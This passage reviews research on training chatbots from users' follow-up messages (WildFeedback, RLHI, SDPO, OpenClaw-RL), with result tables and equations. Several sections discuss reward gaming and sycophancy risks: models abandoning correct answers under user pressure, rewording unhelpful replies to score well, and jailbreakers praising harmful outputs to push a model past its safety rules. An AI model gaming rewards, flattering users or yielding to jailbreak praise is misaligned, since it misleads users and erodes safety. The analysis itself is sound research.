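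More common effects would be much easier to detect. Chai randomly assigned new users to different versions of its chatbot and followed them for 30 days. At the end, it could have asked a sample of each group how lonely they felt and whether they were glad they had spent the time. Their answers would have given direct evidence of whether the longer conversations benefited them.

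## Feedback found in assistants' chat logs, and how far it can be trusted

With general assistants, as with Alexa, a long conversation can be a bad sign, so researchers look at the user's next message. Companies seldom release their chat logs, and most published work relies on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models, mostly from people trying out and comparing the models on a website. WildChat comes from a chatbot that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more odd and ill-defined requests, and WildChat as closer to everyday use.

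Most conversations in both collections have no next message to learn from. Only about a third of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations go beyond a single exchange, and *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports about 41% for WildChat. The methods below ignore single-exchange conversations. This avoids the problem of interpreting silence, which Amazon faced with Alexa, but leaves out most users.

### Five kinds of feedback

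Don-Yehiya and colleagues count part of a user's message as feedback if it refers to the assistant's last reply. They use four negative categories and one positive one:

| Category | Example | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without saying more | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
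| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praises or thanks the assistant | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The counts come from the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one exchange. One of the researchers read them, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. A second annotator reread some of the conversations, and the two agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

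The two largest categories are also the least clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a request for clarification suggests the reply was on the right track, but still count it as negative. They suggest that a repeated request could be more useful because it produces a second reply to the same question, and developers could train on the two replies as a pair, treating the second as better. But the second reply is often no better. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare replies that users had complained about with the same chatbot's next attempt, taking the complaint into account. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the next attempt scored higher only 58% of the time.

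### Finding feedback automatically

To search the whole collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open language model, each conversation and descriptions of the five categories. They told it to copy out any feedback and name its category. They counted a result as correct if it lay within a passage the annotator had marked and was at least half as long as that passage.

On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral flagged 134 cases of feedback, 58 of them correctly. Its *precision* (the share of flagged cases that were right) was 0.43, and its *recall* (the share of real cases that it flagged) was 0.58. When the category also had to be right, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38, but Mixtral never confused praise with complaints.

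Some of Mixtral's mistakes are debatable. One user said they were interested in how the assistant worked, got a general answer, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the annotator classified it as a new question. The categories still helped a great deal. When the researchers removed them and asked only for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the annotator's.

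Across all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the method found 173,859 cases of feedback in 115,312 conversations, with about 15 negative cases for each positive one, compared with closer to 10 in the hand count. It flagged 34.5% of the conversations with more than one exchange, the same share the annotator had found by hand. This match doesn't strongly confirm the method's accuracy, because false alarms can offset missed cases in a total. Developers can still get a reasonable estimate of how common feedback is from labels too unreliable to judge a single reply.

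Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 replies that had received positive feedback. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' replies to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

Most of that gain probably did not come from the feedback. The starting models had been trained to continue text, not to chat, and almost any collection of chats would have improved them. To check this, the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred that model to the starting model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised replies. Adding negative examples raised the 78% to 79%, using KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply rather than pairs of replies to compare.

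### WildFeedback

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, made more use of the complaints. They worked with 148,715 WildChat conversations of more than one exchange:

1. GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4, looked for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude or learning something, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. It labelled 8,186 messages as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied.
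2. For each dissatisfied message, GPT-4o summarized what the user seemed to want, for example shorter and more direct answers.
3. The reply that had drawn the complaint became the worse half of a *preference pair*, which consists of two replies to the same conversation with one marked as better.
4. GPT-4o wrote the better half, with the summary as its instructions and an added line saying that the response should be safe.

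This gave 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model in training wrote both replies, one with the summary and one without, so users had seen neither. Shi and colleagues kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o judged that the reply written with the summary suited the user better.

They trained three small models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of prompts for which GPT-4 chooses the better reply without any user feedback. The table gives the percentage of wins against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions:

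| Training data | Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.9 |
| UltraFeedback, replies by GPT-4o | 30.5 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| WildFeedback, better replies by GPT-4o | 32.4 | 32.9 | 27.9 |
| UltraFeedback, replies by the model itself | 28.7 | 20.2 | 29.2 |
| WildFeedback, replies by the model itself | 30.1 | 22.1 | 36.1 |

WildFeedback came out ahead every time, usually by less than two points, but by seven for Qwen 2 with its own replies. On two other benchmarks, Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the GPT-4o version of WildFeedback than with the GPT-4o version of UltraFeedback. So users' complaints were about as good a source of training data as GPT-4's judgments, and perhaps a little better. The advantage could also come from WildChat's prompts, which were real requests in the middle of conversations.

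Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the two replies in each of 500 pairs. It often preferred the supposedly worse reply when it wasn't given a summary of what the user wanted. When it was given the summary, it chose the supposedly better reply more than 70% of the time for pairs written by GPT-4o. Users' feedback may contain information that a general judge lacks, or some users may want things that make a reply worse for almost anyone else. The results are consistent with both explanations.

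### A more sceptical study

Liu and colleagues tried to build on Don-Yehiya and colleagues' work and got less encouraging results. They annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations, instead of marking only some of the feedback. By this standard, feedback was very common, especially late in long conversations. In 30 of the 34 conversations they took from WildChat, the user's second message contained feedback.

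Estimates of how common feedback is in WildChat vary widely. Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues' extractor flagged 48.5% of the first thousand conversations. Liu and colleagues used a small sample of unusually long conversations, with about six messages after the first, which may explain some of the variation, but the definitions of feedback also differ. Liu and colleagues count a user's request for labels on a chart as negative feedback, though many people would call it a normal next step.

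Automatic detection did badly on the full conversations. With a new prompt that included examples, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. When it also had to distinguish praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it called negative were negative. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of messages contained feedback in the first test and about a quarter in the second, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A language model can easily recognize "that's wrong" as feedback, but it struggles to tell whether an ordinary request means that the last reply fell short.

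Liu and colleagues then trained two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. The simplest was KTO on the original replies, with praised replies labelled good and criticized ones bad. For the others, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the replies in 20,000 conversations and the models learned to imitate the rewrites. MTBench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones from real users, and its scores can be negative.

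| Training data from WildChat | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, labelled good or bad from feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Rewritten replies from random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Rewritten replies that users had complained about | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
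| The same, rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The method in the second row is closest to a next-message reward, and its results are weak. It barely changed Vicuna's MTBench score and lowered its WildBench score. Mistral improved a lot, but much more by imitating GPT-4o-mini's replies in random conversations. With LMSYS data, the same method left Mistral's WildBench score almost unchanged and lowered Vicuna's from 26.0 to 21.3.

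Using the content of the complaints improved results on MTBench but worsened them on WildBench. Even on MTBench, it beat random conversations in only three of the four combinations of model and data. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Later work develops the use of complaint content much further.

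The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' models also did nearly as well when trained on random chats, and they were compared with models that had never learned to chat. Neither study shows that good or bad labels from follow-up messages add much to a model that can already hold a conversation. But the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer and were trained on logs from other chatbots. A developer with far more data, collected from the model being trained, might do better.

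Random errors in the labels tend to average out over hundreds of thousands of examples, but errors that consistently favour the wrong kind of reply do not. Follow-up messages could produce consistent errors of this kind in at least four ways.

### Who gives feedback

Users are much more likely to comment on a reply when they are unhappy with it, so even a good chatbot can receive 15 complaints for every compliment. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 replies are good, that 1% of satisfied users compliment the reply, and that 60% of dissatisfied users complain. The log will then contain 8 compliments and 120 complaints, a ratio of 15 to 1.

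Shi and colleagues acknowledge that WildFeedback probably overrepresents dissatisfied users for this reason. The imbalance needn't matter if developers only compare replies to similar requests, but it does if some kinds of mistake draw more complaints than others. A user whose code won't run finds out within seconds, while one given a plausible but false date for a battle may never find out. A reward based on complaints will therefore penalize broken code far more often than false dates.

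Many mistakes also draw no complaint, as with Chirpy Cardinal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at earlier annotations of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot, in which the bot made 48 errors but users gave negative feedback only 11 times. They found feedback more than twice as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M and argue that people give more of it as chatbots improve. That may be right, but the self-feeding chatbot's users were crowdworkers making small talk, with less reason to insist on a better answer.

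Talkative users are also overrepresented, as they were in Chai's training data. LMSYS conversations average about two exchanges, but those with feedback average 5.5.

### When the user is wrong

A user who complains about a reply may be mistaken. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators marked "that's incorrect" as negative feedback and did not have to check whether the assistant was correct. "Are you sure?" also counts as negative feedback, even if the reply was true and the user was only surprised. Training on such labels could lead to sycophancy by teaching a model to avoid telling people things they don't expect.

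*WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model trained on WildChat, reports that users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, and treats these complaints as noise. Such refusals probably cause only a small part of the noise in user feedback, because Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of replies in both collections, and about as often before complaints as before other messages.

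Vague requests may be a bigger source of error. Users often leave out something they care about and mention it only when the reply lacks it. Liu and colleagues took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to each, one from the request and the complaint and one from the request alone. A reward model then judged which reply better answered the original request. It chose the reply written with the complaint only 9% of the time in WildChat and 19% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 44% and 48%.

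So addressing the complaint often made the reply a worse answer to the question as first asked. The original reply may have been reasonable given what the user had told the assistant. Penalizing it can still be useful if many users leave out the same thing and a model can learn to supply it. If users want different things, the model learns to guess and will often be wrong.

In Saito and colleagues' data, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches and replied "SHORTER" to the result. Most people would probably like a profile text to be short, so it makes sense to train on this complaint, but not on one from a user who wanted the text in a particular dialect.

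### When the user changes the subject

A large share of follow-up messages contain no feedback on the previous reply. *WildReward* used a language model to classify 10,000 messages from WildChat as negative, neutral or positive. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the reply before them.

Developers have to decide what it means when a user moves on without commenting on a reply. If someone gets a recipe for lentil soup and then asks for help with a cover letter, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would record no feedback. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting messages into "refinements", which try to fix a reply, and "follow-ups", which suggest that the user got what they wanted. If the classifier treats the cover letter request as a follow-up, the recipe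 gets a positive score.

A change of subject could also justify a negative score, because dissatisfied users sometimes give up on a subject. In one of Saito and colleagues' examples, the assistant explained how to write a search function and the user next pasted a line of code for displaying search results. The user hadn't marked the explanation as disappointing, but GPT-5.1 classified the message as dissatisfied when it was given the assistant's reply as well as the message, though not when it was given the message alone. The researchers suspect that it mistook the change of subject for annoyance. Over the whole dataset, including the reply lowered GPT-5.1's average precision from about 26% to about 20%, barely better than random guessing.

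*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) provides the best evidence that it is a good sign when users move on to something new. The researchers used text embeddings to measure how far apart in meaning the messages in a conversation were. People gave higher ratings to conversations in which their messages were, on average, further from the assistant's previous reply. That fits the idea that satisfied users move on while dissatisfied ones keep returning to the same point. But it is a correlation over whole conversations, and the researchers expected that a large distance might mean the user was correcting the assistant.

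### Praise for the wrong thing

Positive feedback is rare, so it matters more which requests it comes from. In each collection, Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare 1,000 requests that had led to positive feedback with 1,000 random ones. The first group was slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read some of those requests, they found users thanking the assistant for answering improper requests that it could have refused.

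In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were *jailbreaking*, or trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Liu and colleagues also scored requests on qualities such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. Requests that led to praise scored 0.18, those that led to complaints scored 0.23, and random ones scored 0.31. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, so the problem depends heavily on who uses the chatbot.

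Liu and colleagues found that jailbreakers praise a model to encourage it to go further, so some of this praise is part of the next request rather than a judgment of the last reply. A next-message reward would count it as approval, and training on that reward would make the harmful reply more probable. The study doesn't give a count of these cases, and the differences in toxicity were small. But when a training set has 15 complaints for each compliment, and developers balance it by discarding most of the complaints, a few hundred jailbreakers who praise the model could have a real effect.

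Shi and colleagues took precautions against this. They removed some conversations with a moderation filter and told the models that wrote the preferred replies to be safe, but they warn that these steps are "not foolproof". The safety instruction also works only when a model writes the preferred reply. A reward of 1 for praise can't include such an instruction, so developers using one would have to filter the logs or add a separate penalty for harmful replies.

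### Predicting users' own ratings

Most tests of feedback extraction compare a model's labels with those of outside annotators. In WildFeedback, GPT-4o's labels had a kappa of 0.69 with expert annotators for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, close to the experts' agreement with each other. But the experts were also guessing what users had felt, so a stricter test is whether a model can predict users' own ratings.

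One of the best classifiers in Saito and colleagues' study reached an average precision of 33.1% from the user's next message and 32.0% from the assistant's reply alone, a difference well within the margin of error. The study had so little data that it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the next message. But if the next message does add so little, it would be a poor reason to prefer rewards computed from it to ratings from annotators, who can also read the reply.

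Comparing each message with the user's previous one sometimes helped. One method, which looks for unusual messages, went from 20.0% to 32.8% when it had both messages. The gains were largest for short messages that differed sharply in style from what the same user had written before, such as an abrupt "SHORTER" from someone who usually writes full sentences.

People also differ in how they rate. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning things such as trips and gifts in Chinese. The models did not see the user's next message. When they also had no information about the user, their judgments had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the ratings. Reusing a rating that the same person had given in a similar earlier situation reached 0.33, without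 judging the reply. A model that combined a summary of the user's past ratings with the conversation reached 0.36, and a stronger model reached 0.42 in a test on 20 of the users.

These correlations are low. Even at 0.42, the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings. A large part of what can be predicted seems to be how generously the person rates, which doesn't measure the quality of the reply. The participants were mostly students, so the numbers may differ for other groups.

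Gooding and Grefenstette of Google DeepMind had better results with whole conversations. They collected about 2,100 conversations in which people stated a goal beforehand and rated their satisfaction afterwards from 1 to 5. One model used no text, only measures of the conversation's shape, such as how often the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the goal, and how long the pauses were. Another used the full transcript. Each model predicted which of two conversations the user had rated higher.

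| Study | What users rated | What the model had | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | Single replies | User's next message | 33.1% average precision | 17.8% |
| | | Assistant's reply | 32.0% average precision | 17.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Single replies | Conversation and reply | 0.21 correlation | 0 |
| | | The same, plus the user's past ratings | 0.36 correlation | 0 |
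| Gooding and Grefenstette | Whole conversations | Transcript | 70.0% of pairs correct | 50% |
| | | Shape | 68.2% of pairs correct | 50% |
| | | Transcript and shape | 80.2% of pairs correct | 50% |

The structure of a conversation predicted ratings about as well as its text did, and the two together were clearly better than either alone. The strongest sign of a low rating was the assistant giving nearly the same reply twice. Ratings were also about 0.08 points lower for each extra turn, though Chai and Microsoft assumed the opposite about social chatbots. This pattern was weaker for creative tasks, where people may enjoy exploring a subject.

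The model would be harder to use on ordinary logs because several of its measures compare the conversation with a goal the participant wrote down, and real users don't supply one. Gooding and Grefenstette also did not train a chatbot on the score. A chatbot trained on it might learn to score well by rewording the same unhelpful answer instead of repeating it.

Signals from outside the text may also help. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and used their webcams to track where they looked while reading replies. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Few people would agree to webcam tracking, but mouse movements are easy to record on a web page, even when users read a reply without commenting on it.

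## Training on what the follow-up message says

A complaint often shows what was wrong with a reply. For example, "I said YES or NO only" means that the assistant should have stopped after one word. Reducing this message to a score of −1 discards that information, and training then makes the whole reply less probable, including the "YES" that answered the question correctly. If the developer treats the message as a correction instead, training can discourage only the words after "YES".

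In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to solve problems, using either a right-or-wrong reward or a critic model's comments on each step of its solution. Training on the comments led to scores 16 points higher. But users mostly send only a few words, and they are sometimes wrong.

### RLHI: rewriting the reply

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their method *reinforcement learning from human interaction* (RLHI). They began by having GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat:

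| Type of message | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First message of a conversation | "hi" | 27.07 |
| New request | "teach me speak english" | 40.40 |
| Re-attempt with feedback | "give me 20 more make them creative" | 26.51 |
| Re-attempt without feedback | "give me 20 more" | 4.77 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 1.25 |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were re-attempts with feedback. The category is broad, partly because GPT-4o compared the user's requests with each other, without the assistant's reply. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback.

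They turned these messages into training data as follows:

1. They deleted ChatGPT's replies from the logs and had Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, write new ones, because they did not want to train Llama on another company's output.
2. Wherever the user had made a re-attempt with feedback, Llama revised its reply to satisfy that message.
3. The revised reply became the better half of a preference pair and the first reply the worse half.
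4. A reward model scored both halves, taking into account a profile of the user. Jin and colleagues dropped the pair if the revision scored lower. They also dropped pairs with a very short or very bad first reply, and pairs whose scores were far apart, which often come from unclear requests.

The profile is a list of up to five preferences that a language model infers from the user's messages, such as wanting statistics. Jin and colleagues put it in the prompt and trained Llama with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. For a conversation x, a profile p, a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, it maximizes

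$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pairs move the policy away from that copy. The expression increases as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

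Step 1 creates a mismatch because the users were responding to ChatGPT's replies, not Llama's. A user who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was objecting to the length of ChatGPT's essay, but Llama's essay may have had a different fault or none.

### How much the users' words added

Jin and colleagues tested the models on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 was given a profile of the user and chose between each new reply and ChatGPT's original. The other two columns show results on standard single-request benchmarks, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

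| Training | WildChat users (% wins) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins, adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New replies written without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Replies revised using the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without a profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with a profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

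Most of the gain came from training on new replies written from scratch, without using the follow-up message. This raised the win rate on WildChat by 13.8 points, and using the feedback in the follow-up message added 5.7 more. On the two benchmarks, the feedback added about a point or less.

The last two rows come from training on requests alone, without follow-up messages. Llama wrote 64 replies to each request, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. This method doesn't use a next-message reward, but it gave the best benchmark results.

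The filter mattered even more than the feedback. Training on the revised replies improved results by 23.4 points on WildChat and 17.7 on the benchmarks with the filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. RLHI therefore depends heavily on a reward model to filter out unreliable user corrections, which fits the earlier findings that extracted feedback is noisy.

A human study also favoured RLHI. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of replies and preferred the model trained on revisions over the starting model 72.6% of the time. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of rewriting.

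In a separate experiment, a simulated user pointed out errors in 10,000 maths solutions with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated user got the location of each error from human annotators, so it was much more reliable than most real users would be.

In RLHI, a reply can't earn a reward by getting a warm response. Praised replies don't enter the training data for revisions. A reply that draws a complaint becomes the worse reply in a training pair, and no user has seen the better one. This removes the direct incentive to flatter people, provoke them or end with a question.

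A weaker incentive would remain if developers repeated the process with each new version of the model. Training would make replies that invited correction less likely, but not replies that discouraged people from complaining, because those would never become the worse half of a pair. Jin and colleagues couldn't have observed this because they trained on one fixed set of logs, but they recommend continual training on live conversations as the next step. Profiles could also cause problems, for example if one recorded that someone dislikes being contradicted.

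### SDPO: the reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues use *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), without the rewriting, the classifier or the reward model. Distillation trains one model to match the probabilities of another. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but one has extra information in its prompt.

In SDPO, the extra information is the user's next message, o. The prompt introduces it as a future message and tells the model to use it as a guide. The resulting probabilities, π(· | x, o), are the *hindsight distribution*, which describes how the model would have answered if it had known how the user would respond. The training signal for each token in the original reply is

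$$A_i=\log\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here y_i is the token at position i and y_{<i} is the part of the reply before it. Training makes the token more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if negative. Each follow-up message therefore yields one number per token instead of one for the whole reply.

The table works through the YES or NO example with invented probabilities:

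| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

"YES" gets a positive score, and the comma gets the largest penalty because the reply should have stopped before it. The later words get smaller penalties, since a model that has already written "YES, water" will probably finish the sentence. The scores add up to −3.56, so the model would be about 35 times less likely to write the full reply if it had the complaint in its prompt. A single score of −1 for the whole reply would have penalized all six tokens equally.

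SDPO also works well with changes of subject, which are hard for classifiers to interpret. When a user got a draft email and then asked "What is 27\*4?", the hindsight distribution was almost the same as the original, so the signal was close to zero for every token.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contain about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. IFEval tests whether models obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The hard prompts are mostly maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

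| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (SFT) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

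Most of the gains are small, and the table has no margins of error. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a follow-up message implies. When they trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead of the ones selected for WildFeedback, the gains shrank and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

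The improvement didn't come from imitating the logged replies, since training Qwen3-4B to do that lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But the researchers didn't test how much the users' messages contributed. They could have given the model messages from unrelated conversations, much as Zhao and colleagues shifted the reactions of their simulated customers, and checked whether the gains disappeared.

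Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether SDPO could adapt to one person's taste, the only kind of result their ICML 2026 abstract mentions. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers. The trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 replies and more than 95% of the time after 200 replies. Qwen3-8B also judged these comparisons, with instructions to consider only style and ignore factual correctness. The test therefore shows that SDPO can learn a style quickly, but it couldn't have detected a model that became less accurate to please the user.

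### What a reply gains from the user's answer

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue in Proposition 3.1 that, under idealized assumptions, SDPO maximizes the user's hidden reward. These assumptions are relevant to whether a reply can raise its score by influencing what the user says.

They first assume that users choose their next message o according to a reward r(x, y, o), starting from the probability p(o | x) that they would have said it anyway:

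$$p(o\mid x,y)=\frac{p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}$$

Z(x, y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that the model treats the message as evidence about the reply and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y\mid x,o)=\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(o\mid x,y)}{p(o\mid x)}$$

The average signal for a whole reply, over everything the user might say, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_o\big[\log p(o\mid x,y)-\log p(o\mid x)\big]$$

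By the first assumption, this equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o). The researchers interpret this as the user's reward minus a normalization term. Because that term depends on the reply, a reply with a higher reward may not have a higher score.

The right-hand side of the equation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. It measures how much the reply changes what the user says next. Suppose half of users would normally be pleased and half annoyed. A reply that pleases 90% of them scores 0.37, and so does a reply that annoys 90% of them. Under these assumptions, a reply scores well because it influences the user's message, in either direction.

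SDPO doesn't work this way in practice, because the second assumption is wrong for complaints. Suppose the full sentence and a bare "YES" are equally likely, and the user responds "I said YES or NO only" to the full sentence half the time and to the bare "YES" 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the complaint raises the probability that the reply was the full sentence from 50% to 98%, so if the assumption held, training would reinforce the reply that the user objected to. The real prompt tells the model to use the complaint to answer better, which lowers the probability of the full sentence. The proposition is therefore a poor guide to SDPO's incentives, although the paper calls the assumptions "clearly idealized".

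The actual method probably discourages some of the tricks that simpler rewards encourage. For example, a reply might end by asking whether the user would like a table, and the user might say "yes, a table please". With that message in its prompt, the model would tend to write the table straight away, so training would make the question less likely. Pang and colleagues' "replied" label would have rewarded the question. Training would probably also make an insult less likely if it drew an angry answer.

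But a reply could still get a higher reward by convincing the user of something. Suppose the assistant names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the user writes, "Thanks, I'll look for hotels in Sydney near the parliament." The model's prompt now includes a message that implies Sydney is the capital, which may well make "Sydney" more probable. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that language models tend to adopt views that users state, even wrong ones, and that for short factual questions almost all of the effect comes from the answer the user mentions rather than the user's stated opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test whether this happens in SDPO.

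A user who wrongly corrects a right answer could do similar damage. Models often give up correct answers when users challenge them, and SDPO would train a model to give the wrong answer before anyone had objected. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the length of the reply matters, because a challenge can help a model correct its mistakes if the model has room to reason first. SDPO gives the model no extra room, since the hindsight distribution only re-scores the tokens of an existing reply.

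### OpenClaw-RL: votes and hints

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues train the model behind it while people are using it. When the user responds to a reply, a judge, which is another language model, produces two training signals:

- **A vote.** The judge gives +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, −1 if the user asks for a correction or rephrases the request, and 0 if the message is ambiguous.
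- **A hint.** If the message contains a useful correction, the judge writes it out in one to three sentences. For the YES or NO example, the hint might be to answer with a single word.

The judge reads the reply and the next message, but not the request that led to the reply. Its instructions are also a little inconsistent, because "the user moves on" earns +1 while an unrelated follow-up earns 0.

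A developer could replace the judge with a keyword list, which is about the simplest next-message reward possible. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) do this in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1. They shrink the reward if the user changes the subject. The reward only adjusts which stored notes about the user's preferences go into the chatbot's prompt, and doesn't train the chatbot itself, so a mistaken reward can do less harm. In tests with simulated users, the method mainly reduced the user's effort and improved accuracy only a little.

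OpenClaw-RL does change the model's weights. The judge's hint goes into the prompt, and the model's probabilities with the hint serve as a teacher, as in SDPO. Leaving out a cap on the size of each update, the loss for token i is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\,r\,\rho(y_i)\;-\sum_{v\in S_i}A_v\,\rho(v)$$

$$A_v=w_v\cdot\text{clip}\big(\log\pi_{\text{hint}}(v)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(v),\,-1,\,1\big)$$

Here r is the vote, and ρ(v) is the probability of token v under the policy in training divided by its probability when the policy wrote the reply. S_i contains the four tokens with the highest probability under the policy at that point, and the weights w_v are larger for the more likely ones. The clip limits the effect of any one token. Minimizing the first term makes the whole reply more or less probable according to the vote, and minimizing the second shifts the probabilities of individual tokens towards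 the teacher's choices. If the judge gives no hint, training uses only the vote.

The two terms can conflict. With the invented probabilities from the YES or NO example, the vote pushes "YES" down by 1 and the hint pushes it up by at most 0.41. Training would still make the correct answer less probable, though it would push at least about twice as hard against the comma. Positive votes for other replies would have to offset the drop in the correct answer's probability.

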